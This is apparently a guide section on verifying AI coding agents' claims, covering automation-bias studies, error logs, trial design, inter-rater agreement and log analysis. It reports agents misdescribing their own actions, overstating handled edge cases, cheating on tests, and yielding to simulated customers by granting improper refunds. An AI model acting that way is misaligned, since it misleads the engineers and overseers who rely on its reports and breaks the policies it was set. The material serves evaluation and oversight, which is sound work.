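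A note with every task warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently, and every participant missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. Most missed that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored holidays, which takes no technical knowledge to spot.

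Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. In a second survey, with new AI answers, the researchers set out each step separately, and eight of nine participants spotted the pricing flaw. When the answers also listed alternatives for each step, only four of nine did. The groups are too small to show which format is better, but a layout that helps people see one flaw may distract them from another.

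Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Such results may not carry over to engineers at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. Many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the answer and gained by finishing quickly. An engineer who must repair the software has more reason to check, though a deadline can weaken it.

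*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports a large controlled study in which 447 full-time Microsoft engineers wrote 1,788 reviews of code, some of which contained planted bugs. The supposed author's seniority biased the reviews, but disclosure that the author had used AI did not. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers later required at least one comment. A colleague's silence is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound. However, the engineers judged code and its author, not a tool's statements about the code. Most of the evidence on how people check AI output in their daily work is self-reported.

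### How people say they check

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) is based on 506 usable accounts, out of 527 collected, written by researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each researcher described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable.

For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and observed 14 developers at work. Survey respondents reported their usual practice by ticking methods on a list.

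| Reported check | O'Brien and colleagues | Latif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | 73.3% |
| Reading the code or tracing its logic | 19.4% | 66.4% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% | 26.7% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% | 20.7% |

The groups did different work, but the question format probably explains part of the gap. People tick more methods on a list than they think to mention when briefly describing one task.

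"Running the code" also covers checks of very different quality. One researcher made two small data files with known answers and ran the code on them. Others only looked for an error message. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check. Only two of the 506 accounts mentioned comparing the answer with another AI tool's.

In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed, people's confidence in their own evaluation was unrelated to the number of checks they reported. Confidence was higher among those who trusted the tool more (a correlation of 0.33) and among those who were more confident of doing the task alone (0.30). An engineer deciding how far to rely on a colleague's approval should therefore ask what the colleague ran or read.

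In the Bangladesh survey, 25.0 percent of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and another 44.8 percent read it but expected to miss subtle errors. The rest skimmed it or ran it immediately. Nearly all respondents (99.1 percent) had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, since a single case in a career was enough to count. Those who read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (correlation −0.53). Careful reading may prevent bugs, but conscientious people may also do other things that prevent them.

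Some reported faults, such as a fix that silently disabled validation of user input, did not show up in a quick demonstration and could be found only by reading the code. Readers can also miss faults if the agent's summary influences how they read the code. One respondent said they merged a change after only skimming it because they relied on the agent's confident list of edge cases it claimed to handle.

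People can't report the errors they missed, so self-reports can't show how many there were. Self-reports also depend on memory and on the questions asked. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long project. Some had stopped judging the AI's work and ended up with code they couldn't understand. This emerged only in the students' written answers and group discussions, not in the multiple-choice questions. To measure whether people catch errors, a researcher has to give them material with known errors and record what they find.

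### Matching the checker to the claim

The best way to check an agent's claim depends on where the agent got it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can usually read the requirements in the task description. It has to infer how existing code behaves from the parts it has read, and predict what a fix will do before the fix exists. A careful reader with the task description can check claims about requirements, but claims about behaviour need a test where one is possible.

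| Claim | Check to start with | What another reader can add |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires this | Comparison with the task description | Someone who knows the users can notice an unstated requirement |
| Fact about the code or data | A search or a command | Confirmation that the search covered the right files |
| Explanation of how something works | A small test | A model from another family, given only the claim, can suggest an input that might break it |
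| Diagnosis of a cause | An experiment that removes the supposed cause | Someone who knows the system can name other possible causes |
| Proposed fix | Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it | A person reading the change can notice a missing case or a disabled safeguard |
| Account of the agent's own work | A model that compares each claim with the transcript | A person can review the flagged claims and a sample of the others |
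| "There are no other faults" | Planted defects | More readers may find a fault, but their agreement doesn't show that none is left |

Some claims can't be tested by running anything, such as the claim that a sentence in a technical standard is a mistake. The second reader should then look for a different source. When Agarwal searched the C++ standard for defects, several agents from one model family confirmed a supposed error that was actually a deliberate decision. The committee had recorded the decision only in a paper's list of changes between two versions, so the agents could not have found it by rereading the standard.

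## Running a trial and keeping an error log

To decide how far to rely on a tool, a team needs to check many of its claims, under rules set before seeing any results. Suppose the online shop's engineers want to know which of their agent's claims they can act on without redoing the work. They plan a two-week trial and record every claim they check in an error log.

### Why impressions are not enough

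The engineers need a trial because their impressions of whether the agent is usually right may be wrong. In early 2025, METR tested how well developers judge a similar question, whether AI makes them faster. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, but the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20 percent.

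The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19 percent figure can't be used to predict the effect of current ones. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant to the shop, because they had done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The estimates now leaned towards a speed-up but were also compatible with no effect. If developers held back the tasks where AI helps most, the estimates were too low. METR considered the data weak evidence and began changing the study's design. The shop's engineers can avoid a similar bias by having a script choose which of the agent's reports enter the trial.

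Greg Wilson (2026), in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, lists common errors in measuring AI tools, and several would affect a trial like the shop's. One is comparing results before and after adoption. If the shop had fewer incidents after adopting the agent, the cause might be a new test system or two new colleagues. Another is comparing engineers who like the agent with those who avoid it. Wilson cites a two-year study in which the developers who used Copilot had been more active even before it was introduced.

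Some figures are popular because they are easy to collect. The share of engineers who use a tool measures only how many open it. The share of suggestions they accept measures how many looked plausible, and it can rise when a deadline leaves less time to check. Wilson also warns against measuring the time a tool saves without counting the time people spend reviewing its output and following its wrong suggestions, so the shop's log has a field for checking time.

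Short trials can also mislead because people pay more attention to a new tool. In an analysis of 807 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, development sped up only temporarily, but the code remained more complex. The shop should run its trial after the engineers have used the agent for a month or two.

Companies that sell AI tools fund many of the studies about them. GitHub, which sells Copilot, promoted a study in which developers using Copilot finished 55 percent faster. The task was to write a web server from scratch in 90 minutes, which Wilson considers a poor predictor of how the tool would affect work on a large existing program. A vendor's result can still be sound, but it is more convincing when someone else judges the outcome, as the curl team did with AISLE's reports. A buyer should ask who chose the tasks, what the comparison group used instead of the tool, and whether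 the vendor would have published a bad result.

### What to settle before the trial

The engineers first write down the decision the trial should inform. They choose the question "For which kinds of claim may an engineer act on the agent's report without checking it?" because "Is the agent any good?" is too vague to test.

Next, they decide which cases to use. The agent will do its normal work, and a script will draw one claim of each kind from every report. Claims of the same kind will then come from different reports, which reduces the problem of clustered errors. They also add ten reviews with planted defects, because they can't tell from ordinary work how many faults the agent misses.

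Then they write the scoring rules, including what evidence settles each kind of claim and when a scorer should give up. They audit any test suite or stored answer before using it as evidence.

Last, they decide what result would count against the agent. Without this step, almost any error rate can seem acceptable afterwards to someone who likes the tool. Their rule compares two costs. If a check takes C minutes, acting on a wrong claim costs H minutes, and a share p of the claims is wrong, then checking every claim saves time when

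p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

If a check takes 2 minutes and a mistake wastes 20, the break-even error rate is 10 percent. The engineers agree to check every claim of a given kind unless the whole 95 percent interval for its error rate lies below break-even. If no feasible check would settle a claim, they won't rely on it.

The formula assumes that a check always catches the error and that minutes are a fair measure of the harm. Neither is true for a claim such as "this command won't touch customer data", so the engineers will check such claims every time, whatever the error rate.

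They also record the exact model, tool version, settings, prompts, project instruction files, agent permissions and commit. Any of these can change the result. For example, GLM-5.1 diagnosed faults more accurately in a different tool.

If the trial compares two tools, the scorers shouldn't know which one produced a claim, since they may go easier on a tool they like. Someone who isn't scoring can remove the names, turn both tools' reports into plain lists of claims and shuffle them together. Models have recognizable styles, so it helps to have scorers guess the source of each claim. If they guess right much more than half the time, they probably weren't blind. If the trial tests only one tool, the engineers can mix in claims written by colleagues.

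### What NIST recommends

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST's AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary guidance for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. The draft covers defining objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, though they are useful when time, expertise or money is short. The shop can use the draft as a checklist for planning and reporting, but the engineers still have to check claims from their own work.

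Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network, does not cover evaluations of agents and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources. It explains that agents raise extra questions, such as how reliable they are and how to configure the closed environment they run in.

A second draft, from August, may be closer to what a company needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces it, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments. For statistics, NIST's AI 800-3, published in February, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Simpler confidence intervals are enough for a trial with a few hundred claims.

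NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newest draft on 24 November, and the comment period runs until 22 February. The draft is about measuring uplift, the change in what people can do when they have access to AI. METR ran its trial to answer a question of this kind.

### The fields of the error log

Each entry in the error log covers one claim by the agent. The first field links to the claim in the transcript and quotes it exactly, because a paraphrase can make it look more or less certain than it was. The second field records the kind of claim, which determines what evidence can settle it.

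The third field is the verdict: right, wrong, unsupported or unsettled. Some entries need finer verdicts. Leith gave proposed fixes separate verdicts depending on whether they worked as proposed, needed revision, or worked but were replaced by later changes. The fourth field is the evidence, such as a command and its output, in enough detail for a colleague to repeat the check.

For a wrong or unsupported claim, the fifth field gives the type of error. The sixth gives the severity, which depends on what happens if someone acts on the claim. The shop uses "low" for a loss of minutes, "medium" for hours of work that someone can undo, and "high" for harm to customers or data. A number that is far off is still rated low if nobody relies on it.

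The seventh field records how the claim came to be checked, for example by random draw, a failed test or a customer's complaint. Only random draws can be used to estimate the error rate, because complaints are nearly always about errors. The other entries still help identify types of error. The last field records the time spent checking, which supplies C in the decision rule.

Here are three invented entries:

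| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Three places in the code call the function that sends the email." | "I ran the test suite after my last edit: all 212 tests pass." | "The duplicates in March also came from a slow mail server." |
| Kind | Fact | Account of own actions | Diagnosis |
| Verdict | Wrong | Right | Unsettled |
| Evidence | A search of the same commit finds four; the fourth is in the nightly export | The transcript shows the test run, its output and no later edit; a rerun gives 212 passes | The server's log for March no longer exists |
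| Type of error | Searched only part of the code | None | None assigned |
| Severity | Medium: the fix would have missed one caller | None | High if wrong: the permanent repair depends on it |
| How found | Random draw | Random draw | Random draw |
| Time spent | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 50 minutes |

The second entry is useful because the log must include correct claims to show an error rate. Fourteen errors would be alarming among 20 claims but unremarkable among 2,000. Most checks find no error, and entries for correct claims also show how much effort those checks take.

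Unsettled claims belong in the log too, because they make the error rate less certain. If the scorers sample 24 diagnoses and find 15 right, 3 wrong and 6 impossible to settle, the error rate among the settled diagnoses is 3 in 18, or 17 percent. The true rate among all 24 could be from 12.5 percent, if all six unsettled diagnoses are right, to 37.5 percent, if all six are wrong.

### Types of error and agreement between scorers

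A team can't write a good list of error types in advance, because it doesn't yet know how its agent fails. The engineers start by describing each of the first 20 or 30 errors in a few words, such as "searched only part of the code" or "tested before the last edit". They then group the descriptions that need the same fix. The fix might be an instruction to search the whole project for partial searches, or a script that reruns the suite after every final edit for early tests.

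A second person then uses the list to classify new errors. If an error fits no type, the team adds one. If the two scorers keep disagreeing about the boundary between types, the team clarifies the rule. Leith used this procedure to define the kinds of claim, with two models as scorers, and needed three rounds before new kinds stopped appearing.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which the scorers chose the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two scorers judge 100 claims, and each marks 90 right and 10 wrong. They both choose "right" for 84 claims and "wrong" for 4, so they agree on 88 percent. But two people who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would agree on

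0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of the claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the observed agreement is A and the agreement expected by chance is E,

κ = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. The two scorers in the example agree on only 4 of the 16 claims that at least one marked wrong, so they would have to discuss their disagreements before anyone used their verdicts.

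In Leith's study, the two models chose the same kind of claim in 89.6 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. These figures imply that the models would agree about 47 percent of the time by chance, mostly because around two thirds of the claims were facts.

Splitting text into small parts also makes scoring more consistent. Leith had the two models classify 50 of the user's instructions, each containing several requests. The models chose exactly the same set of labels for 52 percent of the whole instructions (kappa 0.70) and 77 percent of the 128 separate requests (kappa 0.79). Leith tested instructions rather than agents' reports, but an agent's report mixes different kinds of statement in much the same way.

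Kappa will be too high if the scorers calculate it on the cases they used to write the rules. For the classification of instructions, Leith therefore left out the 166 instructions that had helped shape the categories and calculated kappa on the other 512. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since both scorers can make the same mistake.

### Keeping the transcripts

You need the transcript to check the agent's account of what it did. Some diagnoses can't be settled until weeks later, and by then the transcript may be gone, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. The shop's engineers copy their transcripts to the team's storage every evening.

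Teams can also use old transcripts to answer new questions. CAISI, for example, searched logs collected for other purposes for signs of cheating and confirmed the successful cases by hand. Anyone counting events in saved files has to remove duplicates first. Leith found that Claude Code writes earlier events to the file again each time it summarizes a long session. Transcripts may contain passwords or customer data, so the team should remove these and limit who can read the files.

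Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust an agent's test score without examining its logs. They define a log as the transcript together with everything the agent was given, its final answer and the grader's decision. A score alone can misstate the agent's ability, for instance when the agent found the answer online or the grader had a bug. It can also be a poor predictor of performance in real work, where conditions differ from the test. A score can also hide harmful actions; in one set of customer-service tests, for example, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount.

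Their case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must handle requests from a simulated airline customer while following a written policy. They took results from 13 agents and looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two judge models then read the records, without the benchmark's verdict, and decided whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct. The researchers checked each flagged task by hand.

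A review of the 50 tasks found errors in 25. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had faults in the database or the grading. The score was the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

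The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6 percent on the flawed tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent fails would therefore have roughly doubled the score, so the result depends on whether those tasks were flawed. The manual check supports the view that they were, as does an earlier study by another team that found many of the same problems. But the search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was less likely to find tasks that they passed for the wrong reasons, and the 40.0 percent may be too high as a result.

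The records also showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo responded differently to pressure from customers, despite similar overall scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading the records. The first is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary, but designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find. The second is that only the outcome matters. That may be true of a finished job, but a test is supposed to predict future jobs, and a lucky shortcut may not work next time. The third is that judge models reading long transcripts are expensive and make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than doing the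 task, and that a close reading of a few records is worth more than additional runs.

That last reply is plausible, but it needs testing for each judge. FaithDetector, one of the better checkers, still missed about 13 percent of unfaithful claims. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's labels with human ones on records that nobody used to write the judge's instructions. Some of these researchers work for organizations that make log-analysis tools, including the one in the case study, so they stand to benefit if the practice spreads.

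*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also makes defining a purpose its first step. The purpose determines which errors matter. If the shop is searching its transcripts for deleted databases, the search should flag anything suspicious, because such events are rare and a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. If the shop wants to know how often the agent misreports its tests, false alarms and missed cases both distort the answer.

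### A two-week trial, from log to decision

On the third day of the invented trial, the scorers notice that the agent's first four diagnoses are all wrong. The transcripts show that the agent lacked permission to open the mail server's log. The engineers grant it, mark the four entries as coming from a faulty set-up and restart the count of diagnoses. They will report both counts, since quietly dropping bad results would defeat the purpose of the error log.

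By the end of the trial, the script has drawn 270 claims from 110 reports, not counting those four, and the scorers have settled 250 of them. Before the trial began, the engineers estimated the cost of a mistake from past incidents. The checking times are averages from the log.

| Kind of claim | Wrong or unsupported, of settled | 95% interval | Unsettled | Minutes per check | Minutes lost per mistake | Break-even rate |
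|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2 of 88 (2%) | 0.3–8% | 2 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Explanation | 4 of 40 (10%) | 3–24% | 4 | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| Diagnosis | 3 of 18 (17%) | 4–41% | 6 | 45 | 240 | 19% |
| Proposed fix | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3–32% | 6 | 15 | 180 | 8% |
| Account of own actions | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 10–28% | 2 | 4 | 60 | 7% |

The overall error rate, 26 of 250 or about 10 percent, would be a poor basis for the decision. It combines claims the engineers can mostly trust with claims that are wrong one time in six, and it would have been different if the script had drawn more facts.

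**Facts pass** because the whole interval for their error rate lies below the break-even rate. Checking the 88 facts took 176 minutes and found two errors that would have wasted about 40 minutes. Engineers may now act on the agent's facts, while someone continues to check a random one in ten. The margin is small, though. If a wrong fact wasted 30 minutes instead of 20, the break-even rate would be 7 percent and facts would fail.

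The agent's accounts of its own actions are clearly unreliable. Rerunning the commands took 320 minutes and caught 14 errors that would have taken up 840 minutes. From now on, a script will rerun the test suite after the agent's last edit, and engineers will read that result instead of the agent's description of it.

For explanations, diagnoses and fixes, the interval includes the break-even rate, so the trial hasn't shown whether checking them all saves time. Under the rule, the engineers keep checking every one. A team could reasonably choose a less cautious rule for explanations, where the checks took 400 minutes and prevented about 240 minutes of trouble. It should choose before the trial, when nobody knows which rule will favour the tool.

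In four of the ten reviews with planted defects, the agent missed the defect and reported that the code had no serious faults. The engineers have no practical way to verify such a report on real code, so they no longer accept "no problems found" as a reason to release a change. They still read the faults that the agent does report.

The checks took about 41 hours, roughly a week's work for one person. A team with less time could check only accounts of the agent's own actions, which are quick to check and had the most errors in this trial. Some verdicts are provisional. A fix that passed its test in the second week may fail when traffic grows, so the engineers will recheck those entries after a month or two.

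### When to repeat the trial

The results apply to the model, tool version, settings and prompts that the engineers recorded. A new model can be better at one kind of claim and worse at another, so an old error rate can be too high or too low. In the curl project, the share of security reports that described a real vulnerability roughly tripled within a few months.

After a model update, the engineers should go back to checking every fact until they have new evidence. They can get some of it quickly by giving the new model the same tasks on the same saved versions of the code, including the planted defects, and comparing the two models case by case. This comparison is valid only if the new model has had no access to the old tasks, answers and fixes. They also need a new sample from current work, because the old tasks may not resemble it. A sample of 30 new facts would be too small to satisfy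 their rule even if it contained no errors, so they should plan for about as many facts as in the first trial.

When the prompts, the permissions or the tool around the model change, the trial needs repeating, at least on a smaller scale, for the claims the change could affect. For example, if the shop gives the agent access to the release log, the agent's diagnoses need a new error count, but its factual claims about the code probably don't.

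The spot checks can reveal an unannounced change. If the error rate for facts is still 2 in 88, the chance of finding three or more errors in the next 20 checks is about 1 percent. Three errors would therefore be a good reason to compare the recorded model and settings with the current ones, and check every fact again in the meantime.
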